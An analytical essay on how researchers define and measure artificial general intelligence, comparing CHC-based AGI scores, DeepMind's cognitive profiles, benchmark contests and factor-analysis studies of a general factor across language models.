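Hassabis defends the idea of general intelligence but sets a high bar for it. At Davos in January 2026, he called current systems "nowhere near" AGI (Fortune, 2026). By October he expected AGI in two to three years, and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that he defines it as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He doesn't think high scores on fixed benchmarks show that a system has these abilities. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes his alternative, the "Einstein test", which gives an AI only the scientific knowledge from before 1901 and checks whether it can derive Einstein's results of 1905, including special relativity, without hints. A pass would be impressive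 evidence of originality. But almost every human would fail, because the test measures the highest human achievement in one science, so a system could fail it and still have the breadth of an ordinary adult.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used five families of definitions to test the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the performance-based definitions supported the claim. Definitions based on levels of capability, psychological tests and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definitions required evidence about the replacement of human labour. He did all the scoring himself, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so some of the verdicts may already be out of date. Better models could make the verdicts agree more, but a system that performs superbly after enormous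 training would still meet the performance-based definitions and fail those based on learning efficiency.

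## Two definitions of AGI built from theories of human abilities

Hassabis calls AGI a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. To test a system against that description, researchers must list the abilities and decide how well it must do on each. *A Definition of AGI*, from October 2025, takes its list from CHC theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from test scores. Hassabis's company, Google DeepMind, published a list in March 2026 that draws on a wider range of research into the mind and brain.

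### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and level of its abilities. One of the co-authors, Kevin McGrew, helped develop CHC theory.

To turn the sentence into a measurement, Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities based on those in CHC theory and gave each a tenth of the total. They divided each ability into narrower ones, assigned points to these, and wrote sample tasks. The points add up to an "AGI score", and a system counts as AGI at 100%. This table gives the results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, with each ability worth ten points:

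| Ability | A sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
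| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

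The sample tasks are examples of what to test, not a fixed exam. Anyone can check by hand whether a system can do a task, and can add the best benchmarks available at the time. The definition therefore doesn't go out of date when a particular set of questions does, but two careful testers could give the same model different total scores.

The definition leaves out physical skills and touch because it concerns the mind rather than the quality of a machine's sensors or limbs. It also leaves out specialized job skills. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate, so a system could score 100% without being able to replace a tax accountant.

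The definition is meant to cover abilities that well-educated people frequently have, rather than the pooled expertise of all such people. Some of the sample questions are easy by that standard, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Others ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, or the value of k for which the area under kxe^(−2x) from zero to infinity equals 1. A well-educated lawyer who has forgotten calculus would lose points on the last of these, and a historian would lose them elsewhere. Probably very few people would score 100%.

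The ten abilities are weighted equally, but the skills within them are not. Of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, four go to induction (finding the rule behind some examples), two to deduction, two to theory of mind (working out what other people know and believe), and one each to planning and to adapting when a rule changes. Planning counts for one point in a hundred, the same as the speed of moving a mouse pointer. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weight the abilities equally to prioritize breadth. That is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't come from CHC theory, and different weights would have given GPT-5 a different score.

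### Where GPT-5 lost its points

GPT-5 fell 43 points short, 16 of them in long-term memory. It scored nothing for storage, which covers tasks such as recalling an address from earlier in the day or applying a format a team agreed on during the week. For retrieval, it got four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts. One sample question for the latter is about Napoleon's key strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

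GPT-5 lost another 16 points on sight and sound, including the parts of working memory that use them, and four on reasoning and general knowledge. The remaining seven were for speed. It got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic speed, but none for tasks such as reacting to a signal. Those seven points are the hardest to interpret as a lack of intelligence, because a person's reaction time partly reflects their nervous system, while a chatbot's depends partly on servers and network connections.

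The rise from 27% for GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 also needs careful interpretation. Twelve of the 30 points came from tasks involving images or sound, on all of which GPT-4 had scored zero. Adding the ability to handle images and sound can make a system broader, but that is a different kind of progress from improving at on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 gained seven points.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from 2025, so it does not show how far today's AI is from AGI.

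### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth averages 90%, the same as a system that scores 90% on all ten. Many people would call the second system general but hesitate to call the first one general, particularly if the missing ability were memory or reasoning.

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the average because it treats abilities as interchangeable. Excellent mathematics can offset an absent memory, even though someone who remembered nothing for a week or so would fail at most jobs. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the result zero, so the first system's score drops from 90% to 0%, while the second's stays at 90%.

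The two means belong to one family, the generalized means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. For two abilities at 90% and 10%, the three results are 50%, 30% and 18%. If p keeps falling, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati doesn't pick one value of p but averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

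| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% differs slightly from the original 57%.)

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down. With a floor of 1% instead, the same scores give a geometric mean of about 39%, and GPT-5's final result rises from 24% to about 36%. No memory test can distinguish an ability of one millionth from an ability of one hundredth, so the 24% depends heavily on a choice of floor that is unrelated to GPT-5's performance.

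The geometric mean is also fairly lenient until a score gets close to zero. Nine abilities at 100% and one at 50% give a geometric mean of 93%, compared with an average of 95%. Most of the penalty therefore comes from scores near zero, where measurement is crudest. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except for a storage score of 30%. Its average would be only three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

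Fourati supports the stricter score by pointing out that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a set of hard reasoning questions. This is weak evidence because a percentage on a puzzle test depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, and scores on an easier test would have been closer to the ordinary average.

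The argument from human psychology is not much stronger. Fourati cites the positive manifold as a sign that abilities depend on one another, but it shows only that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Research on how working memory limits reasoning in children is more relevant. But GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage did not prevent it from getting full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

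Which mean is right depends on how many abilities each task needs. If each task needed just one of the ten, and tasks were spread evenly among them, a system with nine abilities could do 90% of the tasks and the arithmetic mean would be correct. If every task needed all ten, the same system could do none. Real work lies between these extremes, and neither formula was fitted to data about it. The choice doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under *A Definition of AGI*, because no ability can score above 100%, so each of these means reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do. For a system that falls short, the ten separate scores are more informative than any mean.

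### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's framework reports separate scores without a total. It follows the company's 2023 paper, Levels of AGI, which set out stages towards general intelligence. The stages rated performance and generality separately, each relative to people, so a system had to be both highly capable and broad. The paper did not settle how to determine which stage a system had reached.

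Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, try to fill that gap. One of them is Shane Legg, who with Hutter had once tried to define intelligence without reference to people. Their list has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception** takes in information from the surroundings.
- **Generation** produces outputs such as speech, text and movements.
- **Attention** concentrates on what matters and ignores distractions.
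- **Learning** acquires new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory** keeps and retrieves information over time.
- **Reasoning** draws valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition** monitors and controls one's own thinking, for example by noticing that an answer is a guess.
- **Executive functions** serve a goal through planning, holding back a habitual response, and changing approach.

Two composite faculties combine these. Problem solving applies them to a particular subject, and social cognition applies them to other people.

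Evaluators would first give an AI system many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible, and the tasks should vary in format, since a system may do badly on multiple-choice questions and well on open-ended ones. Evaluators should keep the tasks private so that the answers cannot appear in a model's training data, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results.

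Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma, because they want people whose abilities have had time to develop.

Finally, evaluators would calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty, producing a cognitive profile. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning but the 20th for learning, which would suggest that it could struggle in any job where the work changes. The profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe hypothetical systems, so they illustrate the method but are not findings about real AI.

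They say that a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would, they say, match almost anyone in the sample on every faculty, though they would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions.

Few people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the scores were unrelated across people, one person in 1,024 would do so. Human abilities are correlated, so the actual proportion is higher. If every pair of scores correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, it would be about one in 11. A system that scores below the median on one or two faculties may therefore have a profile much like an ordinary person's.

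Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences. If nearly all adults recognize at least 98 of 100 everyday objects, a system that recognizes 96 ranks near the bottom, although the gap may rarely matter. On a task where people vary widely, the same percentile could indicate a serious weakness, so readers of a profile would need the raw scores too.

Both human and AI profiles contain noise. Burnell and colleagues note that a language model can give very different answers when it repeats a task, that a poor prompt can lower its score, and that a task may not measure the faculty it is meant to. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in every estimate, and suggest item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together.

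### A contest to write the missing tests

The framework needed tests that did not yet exist. Good benchmarks covered problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, but many were public, and few covered several of the other faculties. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design benchmarks for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. Prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall.

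The results were due on 1 June. An opinion piece from nocode.tech, *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one of the four main prizes went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, a benchmark of whether models recognize their own uncertainty. The piece also repeats second-hand complaints from an online forum that another winning entry was obviously the work of an AI. If that is true, it reflects badly on the judging, but a benchmark's value depends on whether its tasks measure the intended faculty, regardless of who or what wrote them.

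A winner in the executive-functions category gives a much fuller account in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The entry, Turn Bench, consists of simple games in which conditions change midway. In one set, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal then changes, which may change which choice is better. In the other set, the player sends creatures into battle and has to find out by trial and error which types beat which.

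All five human testers found the games trivial, but some models did badly. In one game, Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a "critical mistake" but kept building. Qwen3-30B, a Chinese open model, found a winning match-up on its third turn, then wasted turns retesting the losing ones. It settled on a plan around turn 13, after the rules had reversed.

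These failures are recognizable, but a loss doesn't show which ability was lacking. The winner attributes Qwen's loss to a mixture of poor working memory and inflexibility, and counts both as executive functions. The five testers are also far from a representative sample of adults. The winner also acknowledges that good play in Turn Bench may not carry over to practical work, and that the benchmark has not shown stable results when the prompt's wording changes.

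The same account also suggests testing metacognition with bets, because a model's stated confidence may have no bearing on what it does next. If a right answer earns $1, a wrong one loses $4 and declining costs nothing, a player who wants the highest expected winnings should answer only when at least 80% sure. The model's choice therefore shows whether its confidence reaches that threshold, provided that it is playing to maximize its winnings.

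*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry to the executive-functions category, a test of scheduling employees' shifts. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 based on how it compares with the best possible timetable, which optimization software finds. The problems grow from 105 slots to 3,360, and the average score across models fell from 81.5 on the small problems to 28.6 on the large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best overall, fell from 100 to 53.8. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth overall but second among the top four on the largest problems, so a ranking based on small problems would not have shown this strength. However, few people could fill 3,360 slots well by hand, and a model with access to the optimization software would hardly need to plan.

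### Tools and the pass mark

People normally take intelligence tests without a calculator or the internet, because the tester wants to know what they can do unaided. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their products work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and users interact with the whole system.

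They accept the awkward consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when somebody gives it a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The harness can also change what a test measures. If a system looks up a historical event on the internet, the test measures its search ability rather than its memory. Their partial remedy is to give the human sample the same tools, which makes the comparison fair, but the test still measures search ability for both groups.

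*A Definition of AGI* proposes testing narrow abilities directly, because a system might pass a broad task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. By that reasoning, a file of notes that a model rereads each morning would be a substitute for long-term memory, whereas DeepMind's approach would count it as memory if the system recalled what it should. DeepMind's approach seems better for judging what a product can do, and testing narrow abilities seems better for finding out what its designers still have to solve. A score from either approach means little without a description of the tools the system used.

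The two definitions also differ in the standard a system must meet. Hendrycks and colleagues set a clear pass mark of 100%, but base it on an imagined well-educated adult. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind criticize existing efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. The DeepMind framework would supply that comparison, but it has no score at which a system becomes AGI. If a system lagged behind people on any faculty, the framework would show that it lacks the generality of human intelligence, but it can't settle a company's claim to have built AGI.

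The two lists also differ in content. *A Definition of AGI* assigns a tenth of the score to speed. Burnell and colleagues don't include speed among their faculties, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they recommend measuring it alongside them. They treat executive functions and social cognition as separate faculties, while *A Definition of AGI* assigns one point each to planning and adaptation and two to theory of mind. A system with poor social understanding could therefore score in the high nineties under *A Definition of AGI* and still show a large gap under Burnell and colleagues' framework.

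### From differences between people to a list of what a mind needs

CHC theory describes how people differ, so it could leave out essential abilities that every healthy adult shares, such as knowing that a dropped bottle will fall or remembering where they were yesterday. These are among the abilities a machine is most likely to lack.

GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage shows how this matters. Memory tests for people typically measure how much of a story or list someone retains, to distinguish those who remember a lot from those who remember less. All of them can retain something from one day to the next, which GPT-5 could not do. CHC theory has a category for this failure but provides no evidence of how serious it is, because hardly anyone in its datasets had it.

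Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that CHC theory is the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They refer readers to the psychological literature for the theory's limitations. Their answer justifies using CHC theory to organize a comparison with people, but it doesn't show that the ten abilities are necessary for general intelligence or together sufficient for it. The list also covers more than differences between people. It includes common sense that almost every adult has, as well as image generation and the naturalness of a synthesized voice, which have no obvious place in a test battery for humans. These additions are sensible, but they rest on the judgement of Hendrycks and colleagues.

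Burnell and colleagues have a better starting point on this question because they also draw on experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal abilities that everyone normally shares. For example, some patients can no longer learn new facts but can still learn a skill by practice, which is good evidence that the two abilities are distinct even if healthy people hardly differ in either.

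But the resulting list is looser than CHC theory's. Burnell and colleagues note that researchers often count the control of attention as an executive function, and that learning and memory may be hard to separate in a test. They present the ten faculties as a hypothesis and a starting point, and say that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to machines. Machines may also have abilities that the list omits, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. The framework deliberately doesn't specify how a system should achieve its results, which avoids the objection that it requires a humanlike mind.

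Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect that a serious weakness in any one of the ten abilities would prevent a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do. They expect, for instance, that a system unable to plan would struggle with long projects, but they say that researchers still have to demonstrate the general claim. The CHC-based score lacks the same evidence. Neither list of abilities was based on data from AI models, but such data could provide this evidence by showing which abilities rise and fall together across models and which weaknesses go with failures at work.

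## Whether AI models show a general factor

Factor analysis needs only a table of scores, so it can be applied to AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. If models that score higher on one benchmark also tend to score higher on others, the analysis will find a general factor across models. Several teams have tried this since 2023. Most have found such a factor, often stronger than g in people, but they disagree about what it reflects and whether it is weakening.

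### From three factors to one

Ryan Burnell, who later led the work on DeepMind's cognitive profiles, published the first such study with Hao and other colleagues in 2023. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of tests. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. Three factors best summarized the correlations and together explained 82% of the variance. They were comprehension, such as answering questions about a passage; reasoning, including mathematics; and language modelling in the narrow sense of predicting the next word of a text.

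These three factors correlated differently with model size and instruction tuning. Larger models did better on all three, but size correlated more strongly with comprehension (0.70) than with reasoning (0.51) or next-word prediction (0.49). Instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse next-word prediction (−0.50). The negative correlation makes sense because this training moves a model away from simply continuing a text.

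The sample of 29 models was very small for 27 tasks, and 17 of the models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, though a second statistical method grouped the tasks in nearly the same way. The factors also correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so the result doesn't rule out a general factor above them. Later studies left out the next-word prediction tasks, which had the least in common with reasoning, and this probably made a single factor easier to find.

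Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed test results from 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-copies to reach the final sample. They assigned each of 12 tests to one of four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialized knowledge. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in human test batteries.

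The tests did not group into the four expected abilities. A statistical model built on those abilities gave impossible results, including negative variances, and a single-factor model did not fit well either. Ilić and Gignac got an acceptable fit with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, after allowing for three pairs of tests that were especially alike. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, whereas g typically explains 40 to 50% in humans.

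### Omega hierarchical

Ilić and Gignac also reported an omega hierarchical of 0.94. This index is the share of the variance in the total score, rather than in the separate tests, that comes from the general factor:

omega hierarchical = (sum of the general factor's loadings)² / variance of the total score

In the earlier example, matrix puzzles, vocabulary and memory have loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 and correlations of 0.63, 0.54 and 0.42. The loadings add up to 2.2, and 2.2² is 4.84. The variance of the total is 3 + 2 × (0.63 + 0.54 + 0.42) = 6.18, so omega hierarchical is 4.84 / 6.18, or 0.78. Yet the factor explains only 55% of the variance in the separate tests. Omega hierarchical is higher because the parts specific to each test partly cancel out in a total, while the general part accumulates. For the same reason, omega hierarchical usually rises when a battery gets longer.

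The study's omega hierarchical of 0.94 is above the middle or high 0.80s that human batteries usually reach. But its other figures imply a value of 0.87 or less for a plain total of standardized scores, which would be ordinary for people. The squared loadings add up to 7.87, so the square of the sum of the 12 loadings can't exceed 12 × 7.87, or 94.4. The total of 12 standardized tests with an average correlation of 0.73 has a variance of about 108. Dividing 94.4 by 108 gives the limit of 0.87.

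The comparison with people has other weaknesses. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single benchmark, MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability, memory or speed. Human scores on the verbal parts of the Wechsler intelligence scales, which are also fairly alike, correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. AI benchmarks also tend to be long, which reduces measurement error and so raises correlations. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation across models was 0.63. The general factor across models is strong, but the choice of tests may explain much of why it appears stronger than g.

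### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than intelligence because Gignac counts success on familiar tasks as achievement. Leaderboard scores can't establish that the questions were new to the models. The battery also lacked a good test of fluid reasoning. Two of the three tests assigned to that ability were sets of mathematics problems, and in the third, models had to identify the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

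Krakauer says that Ilić and Gignac settled on achievement, but they left the question open. They discuss a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman set in 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Detterman wanted experts to write a new IQ battery for a computer that had not been prepared for it. Ilić and Gignac think language models may partly meet this condition, since developers are not supposed to train on the benchmarks. That seems generous, given how much practice material for school mathematics and history exams is available online.

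They also looked at model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and then climbed slowly between 30 and 80 billion. For the narrower factor of knowledge and reading, the correlation was only 0.11, and gains stopped at around 15 to 20 billion. Models of the same size still differed a good deal.

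### The result in other samples

Other samples have given similar results. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) found one factor behind eight kinds of task in Danish, and close to a single factor in Scandinavian and English collections. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a single general factor on a leaderboard, but it did not explain all the correlations between tests. For example, MMLU and a set of arithmetic problems correlated more than the factor predicted, since both contain mathematics.

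The best recent confirmation comes from Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. To complement their own cognitive tests, they analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This battery was more varied than the one from 2024 and included programming, following instructions, working with long documents, and using tools as an agent.

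Haznitrama and colleagues treat the result partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, which may largely measure the same thing. One of their own tests supports this, since scores on matrix puzzles presented as images correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks. That figure comes from at most ten models, but it suggests that a factor extracted from the usual benchmarks may miss abilities that psychologists consider central to intelligence.

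### Krakauer's five benchmarks

Krakauer asks how the general factor has changed over time. His data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. More than half of the scores are missing, because many tests did not exist when the early models came out and developers no longer report results on some older tests. He could calculate 28 correlations, among eight benchmarks. All were positive, with an average of 0.82.

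Nineteen models had scores on all five of Krakauer's core benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K (school arithmetic in words), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). He used principal component analysis, which gives each component an eigenvalue, the amount of variance it captures. With five standardized tests, the eigenvalues add up to five. His were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component captured 90% of the variance. To check whether chance could explain this, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times. The first eigenvalue of the shuffled data never reached 4.50, and it exceeded 2.06 only 5% of the time.

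Effective dimensionality condenses the eigenvalues into one number. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² / (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 / 20.39 ≈ 1.24

The result would be 1 if a single component captured all the variance, and 5 if all five captured equal amounts. It is 1.24, so the five benchmarks rank these 19 models almost as five versions of one test would. Krakauer also writes that effective dimensionality on these benchmarks rose to 1.9 when reasoning models arrived, which conflicts with his other results. If the first component captures 90% of the variance, effective dimensionality can't be higher than 1 / 0.9², or about 1.23, which is also the value in his summary of the findings.

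The 90% figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks and models. Krakauer's first component captures 93% of the variance with four benchmarks and 22 models, but 62% with six benchmarks, for which only nine models have complete scores.

Later models are better at nearly everything, which by itself makes benchmarks correlate. To remove this effect, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model scored above or below it. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, all ten correlations were still positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component still captured 77% of the variance. This is good evidence that the factor doesn't come only from comparing old models with new ones. But release date is an imperfect proxy for many things, including training budgets, data and methods, which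 can all differ between models released on the same day.

### Whether the factor is declining

Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a comparison of four periods, using all the core benchmarks except GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
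| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He argues that specialization caused the fall from 92% to 64%. In 2023, he says, companies all improved their models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all abilities rose together. They then turned to separate methods, such as training models to reason at length before answering, tuning them for programming, and connecting them to tools.

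The last row describes only four models, too few to support this account. A correlation of 0.43 between two benchmarks, calculated from four models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.91 to 0.98. With so few models, even unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains at least 50% of the variance on average. When Krakauer shuffled the data for the seven models of mid-2024, the first component reached 64% about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with four models. He acknowledges that he couldn't apply his significance test to the last period, and calls its second component suggestive.

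He also repeated the analysis while adding the models one at a time in order of release. The first component's share never dropped below 90%, peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer replies that the early models dominate a growing sample and hide the recent decline. That is true, but splitting the sample into periods has a problem too. Large differences between old and new models raise the correlations in the full sample, while small differences among models of the same period lower the correlations within that period.

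Statisticians call this second effect range restriction. Suppose general ability accounts for 90% of the variance on each of five benchmarks, and the other 10% is specific to each benchmark. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.90, and the first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.90) / 5, or 92%, of the total variance. In a group of models whose general ability has half the standard deviation, the variance due to general ability falls to a quarter, from 0.90 to 0.225, while the specific variance stays at 0.10. The correlations drop to 0.225 / 0.325, or 0.69, and the first component's share drops to 75%, even though no model has become more specialized.

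This matters for Krakauer's strongest evidence, which compares seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 with seven from April to September 2024 on all five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, almost the same drop as in the example. Krakauer argues that time can't explain the drop because there is hardly any trend within six months. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, and scores on MATH were rising by about 34 percentage points a year. The earlier group also included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the analysis, and the much stronger GPT-4. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups, which left less room for the later models to differ. Krakauer notes that benchmarks become less useful as scores near the ceiling, but he doesn't adjust the comparison for this. Specialization may well have increased, but showing it would require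 larger samples with a similar spread of overall ability.

He also argues that models gain in one ability at the expense of others, because after he removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the arithmetic guarantees a result like this. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Five numbers that add up to zero can't all rise together, and if they vary equally, their correlations must average −1/4.

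The leftover correlations between MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and between GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) hint at two narrower factors, one for hard reasoning and one for routine execution. The same pairs had the highest correlations after Krakauer removed the trend over time. But all the correlations in that analysis were positive, so models that did unusually well for their date on one benchmark also tended to do so on the others.

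The role of tools is also uncertain. Krakauer says that the general factor shifted towards knowledge as models handed routine procedures over to tools, and cites a change in the benchmarks' weights when DeepSeek V3 was added to the sample. But the weights rotated by only 6.4 degrees, so the old and new weights are almost perfectly aligned (a cosine of 0.994). He also describes these benchmarks as designed to test models without tools, which makes them poorly suited to measuring the effect of tools.

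### Possible sources of the factor

Finding a strong general factor doesn't establish what causes it, as Thomson's bonds model showed for g. In AI models, some of the possible causes have no close equivalent in people.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is an obvious possible explanation for a general factor. More compute usually improves performance on most tasks, so differences in compute between models would create a general factor. Companies often keep their compute figures secret, so researchers tend to use the number of parameters instead. This is a rough substitute, because a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little.

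Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Across 19 difficult tasks, the average correlation between task scores was 0.64. After Kearns subtracted what size alone would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from about 62% to 49%. Size therefore accounts for part of the general factor, but a substantial factor remains.

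Kearns' stronger evidence is that a factor with 72% of the shared variance splits into two, with 41% and 36%, in a statistical model that includes the AI models' size. That statistical model also rescales the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for flattening near the maximum. With the rescaling but without size, the split is almost the same, at 41% and 37%, so the rescaling seems to have caused it, with little contribution from size. The number of factors can thus depend on how researchers treat very low and very high scores.

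Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed individual questions from six benchmarks on a public leaderboard of over 4,000 models. They estimate that about 40% of the variation in scores is linked to model size and about 9% to who contributed the model. The contributor mattered more than the model's architecture. Contributors differ in many ways, including how they train and document their models, so the 9% doesn't measure cheating or any other single practice.

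Hardy and colleagues compared six structures for how AI models' answers might depend on underlying abilities. One of the best was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. When used to predict held-back answers, it assigned a higher probability of being correct to a correct answer than to a wrong one about 95% of the time. But a structure with six unrelated abilities predicted them equally well, so a model's other answers on the same benchmark are apparently enough to predict how it will do on the next question. The general factor is needed to explain why the benchmarks correlate with one another, and the structure with unrelated abilities fitted those correlations clearly worse. No structure accounted for all the similarities between questions, so some answers go together for reasons unrelated to the abilities in the analysis.

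Hardy and colleagues also warn that many of the 4,000 models are closely related, because developers often retrain an existing model slightly, compress it, or merge it with another. Suppose a leaderboard lists 50 variants of a strong model and 50 of a weak one. Any two benchmarks on which the strong model wins will correlate highly across the 100 entries, although the evidence comes from a single difference between two models. Ilić and Gignac reduced this problem by dropping models with similar names and the same number of parameters. Related models with different names could have remained, so their 591 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

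Krakauer mentions two more possible sources of a general factor. Companies train their models on overlapping texts, and nearly all the models use the same neural network design, the transformer. A feature that every model has to the same degree can't explain why some models score higher than others, but it can determine which abilities improve together. If the same web pages cover history, arithmetic and programming, a model that learns more from those pages will get better at all three, even if the skills have little else in common.

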